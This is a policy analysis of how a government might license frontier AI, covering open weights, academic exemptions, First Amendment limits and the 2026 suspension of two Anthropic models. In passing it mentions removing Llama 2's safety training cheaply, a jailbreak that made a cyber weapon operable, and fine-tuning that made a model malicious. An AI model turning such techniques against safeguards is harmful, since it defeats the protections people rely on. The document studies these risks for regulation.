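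An agency can skip public comment or the waiting period for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did with the waiting period for a rule on chip sales to China in October 2023. Congress could also set a deadline for the final rule or exempt threshold updates from some rulemaking steps. These shortcuts seem reasonable for a modest change to a numerical threshold, but replacing compute with a capability test deserves public comment because outsiders may well spot problems that officials have missed.

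### Discretion or fixed rules

Designation is the quickest method, since it takes one decision about one model. It is also harder to evade. A company that knows the threshold is 10^25 FLOP can plan a training run of 9.5 × 10^24, but in the EU the Commission may designate the model anyway.

When designation depends on seven criteria, investors can't easily tell whether a $50 million training run will need a license. Officials could also designate a model from a company they dislike and ignore a similar one from a company they favor. Mowshowitz saw the same danger in letting officials score an applicant's reputation.

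Published criteria, written reasons and a right to appeal reduce the danger of case-by-case designation. The European Commission is bound by all three, whereas the Trump administration declined to publish its framework for frontier models. A developer below the EU's compute threshold can at least use Annex XIII to estimate how likely the Commission is to designate its model.

Case-by-case designation also takes staff. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If developers contested the coverage of 40 models in a year, and each case took three officials four months, those cases would need 40 full-time staff, more than the whole unit. The Commission would have nobody left to look for dangerous models below the compute threshold. If compute is the first filter, officials can reserve individual review for the few models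 near the top of the compute range that the filter misclassifies.

When a model is designated under EU law, the developer's duties begin as soon as it is told of the decision, which is manageable when those duties are to write a risk assessment and improve security. If a license requirement began at the same moment, a company halfway through a training run, or with a million customers, would immediately be breaking the law. The agency would need to issue a temporary license along with the designation, with conditions on security and further training, and order an immediate halt only for models it had strong reason to think were dangerous.

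## Open-weight releases and academic developers

An order to halt a model works only while someone controls every copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026, that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. If it had published the weights, it couldn't have switched off the copies other people had downloaded.

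### What publication changes

Officials who grant a model permit assume that people will use the model they examined, but anyone who downloads the weights can change them. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

Licensing the whole company works no better for open-weight models, because the company can't monitor or fix copies on other people's computers. Licensing data centers also does little, since a downloaded model may need only a few chips to run.

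California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, reflected this limit. It would have required a developer to be able to shut its model down completely, except for copies outside the developer's control.

Some safeguards may keep working after a model's weights are downloaded. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered text about biological threats out of a model's training data. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach it the subject, though it could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. A regulator could make such filtering a condition of open release. The Future of Life Institute has proposed a broader duty, requiring developers to take all reasonable measures to prevent harmful retraining. Filtering would probably do little about hacking, because training a model to write good software also teaches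 it most of what hacking requires.

### How four texts treat open weights

The lapsed Senate bill of December 2024 counted open release as deployment, so a developer would have had to send the same notice before publishing a model as before selling access to it. But the developer could have released the model before officials finished their review. Officials could still have prohibited further service of a hosted model, but once weights had been published, a prohibition that came two months late would have been nearly useless.

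The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft is much stricter. It requires a permit to possess the weights of a high-concern model, so anyone who downloaded the weights would apparently need one. The draft tells officials to weigh the benefits of "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development" against the difficulty of withdrawing an open model, and forbids automatic refusals. Mowshowitz finds this hard to take seriously. By his count, an open model would fail five of the eight considerations for deployment, including traceability, monitoring and protection against later modification. He concludes that a high-concern model with open weights would have to be illegal. He is probably right about the result of the scoring, so the draft's fee waiver for open-source projects would mostly go to applicants who are then refused a permit.

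The EU's AI Act, which is in force, exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. According to Aspen Digital, the reporting is lighter because open models are already more transparent. The Commission doesn't treat a model as open-source if its license allows only research or excludes companies with many users. Models that pose systemic risk don't get the exemption either, which is sensible because publishing a model provides some of the information that documentation would but does nothing to prevent misuse.

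The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, now rescinded, included data center authorizations and required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The license requirement did not cover open models.

According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), if a company trained an open model further and kept the result closed, the rule controlled the new weights only when the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. For an open model of 2 × 10^26 operations, the extra training would have had to exceed about 6.7 × 10^25, assuming the total includes it. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open model, so each better open release would have loosened the control.

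As a result, a company that couldn't get a license to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could have published them worldwide. That makes some sense for export officials, who want to protect a technological lead and generally don't control published information, but it would make no sense in a law meant to prevent catastrophes.

No American law requires developers to get permission before publishing model weights. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency in the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them. The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would order a study of the security of open models, which the Cato Institute worries could be a first step toward regulation. The Trump administration's unpublished framework might also cover open releases, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists its coverage among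 the things outsiders don't know.

### How far open models trail

A rule against publishing a model achieves less if someone else will soon publish one that is just as capable. Epoch AI has measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones:

| Published | What Epoch AI compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | The same index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
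| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6–7 months |

The general index may make open models look slightly better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares results on 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

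Even the longer lags are short for a regulator. They suggest that if a closed model shows a new hacking ability in January, an open model will match it by July or August. The Senate bill's full sequence of review, second review and appeal could have lasted about nine months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

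The lag could still change. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that Anthropic accused unnamed parties of copying Claude's abilities on an industrial scale and added new defenses in October. If open developers rely heavily on such copying, good defenses would slow them.

### Spread against concentration

The argument over restricting open weights intensified after the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, according to Truth on the Market. A July 24 industry letter urged the U.S. government to avoid premature limits on open weights. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organizations had signed by August 3, according to Microsoft, which hosts the letter. Microsoft also rents out computers that many companies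 use to run open models. Anthropic and Nvidia also opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued against concentration three years earlier in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They point out that if thousands of apps depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. Employers that use the same hiring model may also all reject the same applicant. They want academics, companies and nonprofit groups to build and evaluate leading models, so that a few firms don't control them.

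Open weights also let outsiders study a model's internals, which they usually can't do through a developer's interface. Mark and Scher cite a 2025 experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations. The researchers found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in open models, and anyone could examine the open ones to find out why. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* adds that many universities build on open models, and that American restrictions would push users toward Chinese ones.

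These are good reasons to have open models in general, but they don't show that a company should publish a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, since other researchers can study a less dangerous one. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they make the business decision to publish. A mistaken refusal can also be reversed later, unlike a mistaken release.

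Refusing to let an American company publish a model's weights prevents very little if an equally capable Chinese model is already free online. The Senate bill handled this badly because it measured a model's danger against what someone could do without access to any covered frontier model. Officials would have had to ignore an equivalent model that was already public. A licensing law should compare a new release with the weights in circulation, and officials should expect the result of that comparison to change every few months.

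### A university with a borrowed model

Suppose an American university laboratory downloads a Chinese open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The laboratory rents 512 chips for ten days and fine-tunes the model to study how models refuse dangerous requests. The fine-tuning uses about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP and costs roughly $246,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The researchers then publish a paper and put the new weights online.

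| What the law licenses | Who needs the license | What officials learn about the university's model |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI | The Chinese developer, if it spends that much and American law can reach it | Nothing |
| High-concern models, under the 2024 draft | The university, for holding, training and releasing the model | A great deal, if the university applies |
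| Data centers | The cloud company | That a university rented 512 chips for ten days |

Under a company license, nobody in the United States has to apply. The Chinese developer may have no American office, and the university spends far too little to need one. The developer could also fall below a revenue threshold, since it gives its models away.

The model permit covers the university, but its requirements are heavy for a ten-day experiment on a file that anyone can download. A professor would have to forecast the model's capabilities, secure the weights and wait up to 60 days for a panel. The Senate bill similarly counted anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as a developer, with no minimum amount of compute and no exception for universities. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The EU's rule on modified models would exempt this laboratory, because the threshold is a third of the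 original compute and the laboratory used about one 700th.

There could also be a great many permit applications. A search for Llama 2 on the sharing platform Hugging Face in 2023 returned 3,276 models, most of them presumably modified versions. Llama 2 was not dangerous enough to need a permit under the draft, but a future open model that did need one might be just as popular.

The data center license burdens the researchers least. The cloud company checks that the university is real, sees that the job uses far less compute than any likely threshold, and doesn't look at the weights. It therefore wouldn't notice if the laboratory was making the model better at designing viruses.

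### Exemptions for academics

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. If a developer transferred all its rights in a model, the recipient took on the developer's duties. Later amendments rewrote the act's definitions, but a licensing law could use the same academic exclusion.

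A university will mostly need the exclusion when someone else pays for the computing, which is also when the exclusion could become a loophole. Few universities could pay for a 10^26 FLOP run, which costs about $140 million. Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 chips of about the same speed as an H100. At 40 percent utilization, it would need 53 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and over 17 months to reach 10^26.

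For example, a company could donate $150 million of chip time to a university where several of its researchers hold part-time posts. Those researchers could train a frontier model there as academic research, and the university could publish the weights. The company could then download the model and sell access to it. New York's transfer rule wouldn't apply, because the university would have kept its rights and only let everyone use the model. Most companies wouldn't want to share an expensive model with their competitors, but one that planned to publish the weights anyway would lose nothing by doing this.

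Legislators could close most of this gap by limiting the exclusion to runs below a compute ceiling and ending it when the weights leave the university. The second condition would make it harder for other scientists to check the results, because they need the weights to do so. Mark and Scher go further and argue that an approval system must cover academic models as well as commercial ones to screen every powerful model.

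A spending floor exempts universities without mentioning them. The floors in the Center for AI Policy's 2025 proposal, ARI's blueprint and Ball's draft statute would all exempt this laboratory, even though Ball's draft treats whoever fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. A floor is harder to abuse than an exclusion based on accreditation, provided the law counts donated computing at its market price.

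The fast track in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft is of limited use to academics because research on a general-purpose model might not qualify. The draft waives the fee for research, but applicants would still need the forecasts and security, which are the expensive parts of an application. The EU exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, though a university that releases its weights publicly may lose that exemption.

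Academic developers could also work under a single license held by the operator of a public research cluster. The United States has a pilot program called the National AI Research Resource, and SB 53 directs California to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. The operator could handle security and identity checks for all users. Committees already decide which projects get time on such machines, so they could also ask about dangerous capabilities. This arrangement would suit experiments in which the weights stay on the cluster, but publishing the weights would still require a separate decision.

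### Is a license to publish weights a prior restraint?

A prior restraint blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward, and American courts usually presume it is unconstitutional. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz replied that critics of this kind say the same about every bill. That may be fair, but the courts have not settled whether such a system would be constitutional.

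Two of the main precedents involve academics. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged a rule that required him to get an export license before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, holding that programmers use source code to express ideas. The court then withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and never issued a binding one. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code does.

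Weights are much harder to read than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they work mainly as instructions to a machine, and Mark and Scher agree that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, so a law against spreading dangerous ones targets what they do. Another Lawfare essay disagrees, arguing that language models have a good claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, and that courts should apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test.

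In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks the answer is unclear but advises legislators to include First Amendment protections. Mark and Scher list the protections that courts have required of other licensing schemes: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft sets a deadline and allows appeals, but its vague scoring and the burden it puts on applicants would make it easier to challenge in court. The Senate bill would probably have held up better, since it called for standardized rubrics and put the burden on the Office.

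If judges decide that a safety test restricts particular content, such as instructions for making a weapon, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could succeed for biological weapons. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on aiding terrorist groups, even when the aid was training in peaceful conflict resolution. Mark and Scher are less sure that a court would accept the more speculative danger of losing control of an AI system.

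The government may also win in court too late to stop a release. In 1979 a judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Once copies of a model's weights are on enough computers, a court order against the developer would likewise fail to contain them.

Licensing data centers avoids most of these problems, because rules about locks, chips and customers' identities don't restrict what anyone publishes. Mark and Scher treat hardware as entirely outside the First Amendment. That may be slightly too confident, because the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink in 1983. Licensing a company is probably safe too if the conditions concern its security, staff and finances. In 2000 an appeals court let the government require a seller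 of automated trading software to register, partly because customers were meant to follow the program's signals mechanically.

However, a company license that forbids publishing weights without approval would face the same challenge as a model permit. A data center license is easier to defend, partly because it does little to restrict publication. A developer that already has the weights can upload them from an ordinary computer.

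## What a regulator can stop, and when, under each choice

A regulator can only suspend or withdraw what it has licensed. If it licenses a company, one order can halt everything the company does with AI. An order against a model or a data center is narrower, and who loses service depends on which one the order targets.

| | License held by the company | Permit for a model or training run | License for a data center |
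|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest moment officials can act | Before the company crosses the trigger, and on any day afterward | Before the run, if training needs a permit; otherwise before release | Before the site opens, and later at each large order for chips |
| What stops | Everything the license covers, including internal use | One model or one run | Training and hosted use at licensed sites |
| Who else is hurt | Customers of all the company's products | Customers of that model | Other customers, if officials close the whole site |
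| Can officials reverse it? | Yes, but staff and customers may have left | Yes, at some cost | Yes, at some cost |
| How a developer might evade it | Move the work to a new company below the trigger | Present a new model as an update to an approved one | Rent chips abroad or split the work |
| What officials must prove to act against a license holder | The company broke a condition | The application was false, or the model is more dangerous than it seemed | The operator broke a condition, or a particular customer did something that justifies cutting it off |

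Officials can act earliest if they license data centers. They can refuse the license while the site is under construction, before anyone trains a model there, but at that stage they know nothing about the model. A training permit lets them decide later, after reading the developer's plan. If the law requires a permit only for release, they have to wait through training and internal testing, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. Because a company's license already exists when something goes wrong, officials can suspend it at any time, even for conduct unrelated to a particular model, such as dismissing the security team.

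A company license is also hard to suspend because it covers so much. Suppose a developer has 200 million users, and thousands of businesses have built software on its models. Suspending the license would cut off all of them because of one bad model, and the official who signed the order would have to justify it to the hospitals and banks that lost service. The developer would know this and might not take the threat seriously. A licensing law can reduce the problem by allowing partial suspensions, which could forbid new training runs while existing products stay online. Closing a data center would also cut off customers who had nothing to do with the problem, so officials would normally tell the operator to cut off one account instead.

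All of these orders are reversible in principle. A hosted model can go back online within hours, and a paused training run can restart from its last saved copy. But 25,000 idle chips rented at $2 an hour each cost a developer $1.2 million a day, or $72 million over a 60-day review. A suspended company may also lose researchers who don't want to wait. Acting too late is worse, because officials can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

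Developers would try to evade each order in a different way. After a suspension, researchers could leave with their methods and start a company that spends too little to need a license. A developer that lost one model's permit could make modest changes to an older, approved model and argue that its permit still applied. One that lost access to licensed data centers could go abroad or spread the work over several providers.

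Whatever the license is for, an applicant normally has to persuade officials to grant it. Once it is granted, the burden usually shifts to the government, because the holder now has something to lose and courts expect the government to justify taking it away. This is most awkward with data centers, because the operator may have followed every rule when a customer commits misconduct. Officials therefore need a law that lets them order the operator to drop that customer.

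### A hidden test result

Suppose a licensed developer released a model two months ago. A former employee now shows the regulator that the company had tested whether the model could help novices make a pathogen, got an alarming result and omitted that result from its application. The company also sells an older model that hospitals use to summarize patient records, and is halfway through training a successor.

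If officials suspend the company's license, the dangerous model goes offline and the new training run halts, but the hospitals also lose a model that no one has complained about. The company will probably argue that one team hid the result and that the punishment is out of proportion.

If officials withdraw the model's permit, the hospitals keep their service. The case is also easy to prove, because they only have to compare the application with the company's own records. But the people who hid the result can keep training the successor. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would let officials count the episode against the company when it next applies, though the new model may be finished by then.

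Cutting off the company's computing power stops the new run and takes both hosted models offline. This works well if the company rents its chips, but much less well if it owns the data centers, because it would have to carry out the cutoff itself. The cutoff also does not affect copies running elsewhere, such as one on a business customer's own servers or one that a thief has taken. A rival may also have spent the two months training its own model on the dangerous model's answers, and no order against the developer would affect the rival's model.

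With all three powers, officials would probably withdraw the permit the same day and leave the older model online. They would then use the company's license to freeze the new run until inspectors had checked its other test results. The data center operator could confirm that the run had stopped.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the American government did something close to withdrawing a model's permit, although it had never issued one. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which the government could review frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Soon afterward, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which the law firm HSF Kramer described as essentially Mythos 5 with extra safeguards.

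The Commerce Department's letter barring foreigners from both models reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The ban included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, whom the order didn't cover. Its other models stayed online.

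The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that made a cyber weapon operable. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

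Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that no report of an expert-led evaluation accompanied the decision, so outsiders have little to judge it by. Sacks may have been right about the jailbreak, but a regulator that withdraws a product from so many people should be able to show its reasons.

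On June 26, Commerce let a limited group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable by July 1. The order was reversible, but some of its effects may last. HSF Kramer now advises businesses that rely on American AI to plan for suddenly losing it.

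### What legal power Commerce used

Commerce used the Export Administration Regulations, which control what American companies send abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter was an "is informed" notice. Commerce can use one to tell a single company, in confidence and with immediate effect, that it needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applied to two named models, so Anthropic could still sell its other models and train new ones.

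The legal basis was shaky. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but barred everyone who wasn't an American citizen or lawful resident. It didn't specify the military use. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

A larger problem is that using a model may not be an export. Giving a foreigner the weights probably counts as one, because whoever has them can run the model, but an ordinary user only sends a prompt and receives an answer. In a 2016 rule, Commerce said that potential access to a technology doesn't amount to releasing it. Commerce could argue that Fable is different because a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. But as Harvard Law Review points out, the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an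 export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, under which particular answers could be controlled technology if they help someone develop a cyber weapon. This fits the government's worry better, but it would justify blocking those answers rather than the whole model, unless the filters didn't work. Rozenshtein also notes that a ban on sharing the weights with foreigners could exclude some of the researchers who would fix the problem. A licensing law should let safety staff of any nationality keep working on a model after its permit is withdrawn.

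Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of challenging the order in court. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may also serve other companies better than litigation. That is probably good advice for a company losing customers every day, but when companies cooperate, courts get few chances to decide what the government may do.

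### Voluntary or licensed?

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 under limits the government had requested. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that only about 20 companies got access and that the government had approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had "shared" the companies' participation with the government, which leaves unclear whether OpenAI needed permission or was just informing officials. OpenAI added that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

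The think tank calls the result a de facto licensing system. It argues that no single step created the system, but that after the order against Anthropic, every developer knew what could happen if it refused a request. People with very different politics agree. The libertarian Cato Institute describes it as "a licensing system in disguise". Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that events had confirmed his prediction of involuntary preapproval, made when Trump signed the executive order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing, because the decision came after release and followed no agreed test.

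The administration maintains that its framework is voluntary, and the executive order disclaims mandatory licensing. Just Security wrote that the president couldn't lawfully have required licensing without authority from Congress, and expected courts to stop any attempt.

Both descriptions are partly right, because the two cases differ. Commerce imposed a real license requirement on Anthropic, though only for foreign nationals and only for two models. OpenAI could legally have ignored the government's request and released GPT-5.6 to everyone. No law prohibited the launch by default, so it wasn't licensing under Guha and colleagues' definition. But OpenAI knew that Commerce could send it the same kind of letter and have its model offline by evening. In practice, it held the model back and waited 12 days for a favorable answer, much as a license applicant would.

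Developers faced the delay of licensing but got few of its protections. They had no published standard to meet, no reasons they could challenge before an appeals board, and no permit that would make a later order harder to justify.

### Who has to act first

The June letter let the government act first and argue later. Congress is considering several other arrangements, none of which is law:

| Text and status | Who acts first | Is the model available during the dispute? | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive? |
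|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy draft of 2024 (proposal) | The developer applies for a permit | No | The developer |
| Senate negotiators' draft (unpublished in September 2026) | The government blocks the release, and the company can go to court | Probably not, unless a judge suspends the order | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft bill (leaked in October 2026) | The Commerce Department asks a court to block the model | Yes, until the court rules | The government |

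Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposes giving the government legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The draft bill that the company circulated in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, would make that authority hard to use.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out the conditions for suspending a model. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It must also involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Commerce is the only agency that could suspend a model, and it would have to make its own case to a federal court.

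Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

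Officials might be unable to stop the hypothetical developer that hid a test result under this bill. They could prove the deception from its records, but that wouldn't prove an imminent catastrophe. They would have to show that someone was likely to use the model for a bioweapon soon, which a laboratory test can't establish. Under a permit system, they could act on the false application alone.

Regulators might not learn of the result at all. Under the draft, evaluators can certify themselves and take payment from the company they examine, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk has 72 hours to report it. If Commerce then needs a week to prepare its case and the judge needs another to decide, the model could stay available for 17 days after the discovery. Fable was offline for about that long in June under the opposite arrangement.

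Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court requirement in a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wants courts to guard against abuse but accepts that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also says the bill wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, Commerce could avoid the court by sending another letter like the one in June, and the bill would give Anthropic little protection from the process it objected to. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the provisions that override state law.

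Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing the case, because some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent. He notes that even the workplace safety law that Cimino compares the bill to lets a court issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. That suggests a reasonable compromise in which a judge could block a model within hours on Commerce's evidence, then hold a full hearing within a couple of weeks at which the government had to justify keeping it offline. The Center for American Progress also wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary and open to challenge in court, perhaps with a congressional override.

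The Senate draft comes closer to that. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also create a duty of care for developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. Such a request would put part of the burden on the developer without making it wait for a permit.

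Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reports that the senators were divided over how much power the government should have. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, reports that they had come close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold.

Another bill, introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Officials would find it much easier to show that a system is capable of great harm than that the harm is imminent, which would make the power more useful in an emergency and easier to abuse.

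### Powers the government already has

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys what American officials could do without a new law. Written in 2024, it concludes that existing powers can't support a complete licensing system. Several of them could stop particular things, though:

| Power | What it could reach | Record when the survey appeared | Main limit |
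|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Hardware leaving the country | In regular use | Chips already in American data centers |
| Defense Production Act, power to allocate goods | Hardware at home, and through it training | Unused since the Cold War | Courts might reject such a broad use |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Computers and data centers in a national emergency | Never used | The law is about radio and electronic devices |
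| Emergency economic powers | Foreign customers of cloud companies and AI models | Basis for a proposed rule on identity checks | Exempts "informational materials" |
| Conditions on federal contracts and grants | Training and release | Common for other purposes | A company can give up the money |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) powers over unfair or deceptive practices | Training and release | Settlements that made companies delete models | Works case by case |
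| "Is informed" letters | Exports, including perhaps access to a model | Sent to Nvidia about chips in 2022 | Published software and data are mostly exempt |
| Laws against biological and chemical weapons | Release | No case about a general-purpose tool | Officials may have to prove the developer knowingly helped |

Powers over hardware work best at the border. Officials regularly block chip exports, and a committee that reviews foreign investment can recommend that the president block the purchase of an American chip or AI company. The government's powers inside the country are much more doubtful. The Institute for Law & AI describes how the government could, in theory, use the Defense Production Act to allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, which would amount to a partial license. The institute considers this unlikely, because even during the COVID-19 pandemic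 the Biden administration used the act to increase production rather than restrict it. The act was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

Conditions on federal money could cover training more easily. The government could refuse contracts to any laboratory that trained a frontier model without following set precautions, and could forbid its contractors from doing business with laboratories that ignored them. A developer with few government customers might give up the contracts rather than follow the precautions.

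The survey expected export controls to be applied to releases in new ways, as they were in the June letter. Its discussion of the FTC is probably more relevant when a developer hides a test result. If the developer had told customers that its model had passed its safety tests, the FTC could argue that it had deceived them, without having to prove an imminent catastrophe. In earlier FTC cases, companies agreed to delete models they had built with illegally collected data. But customers would keep using the model while the FTC investigated and then sued or negotiated a settlement. The survey also finds little sign that the agency wants responsibility for dangers such as weapons.

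None of these powers works as a license for the developer itself. If a developer trains on chips it already owns, takes no federal money and keeps the model in-house, officials have no tested way to stop the training run.
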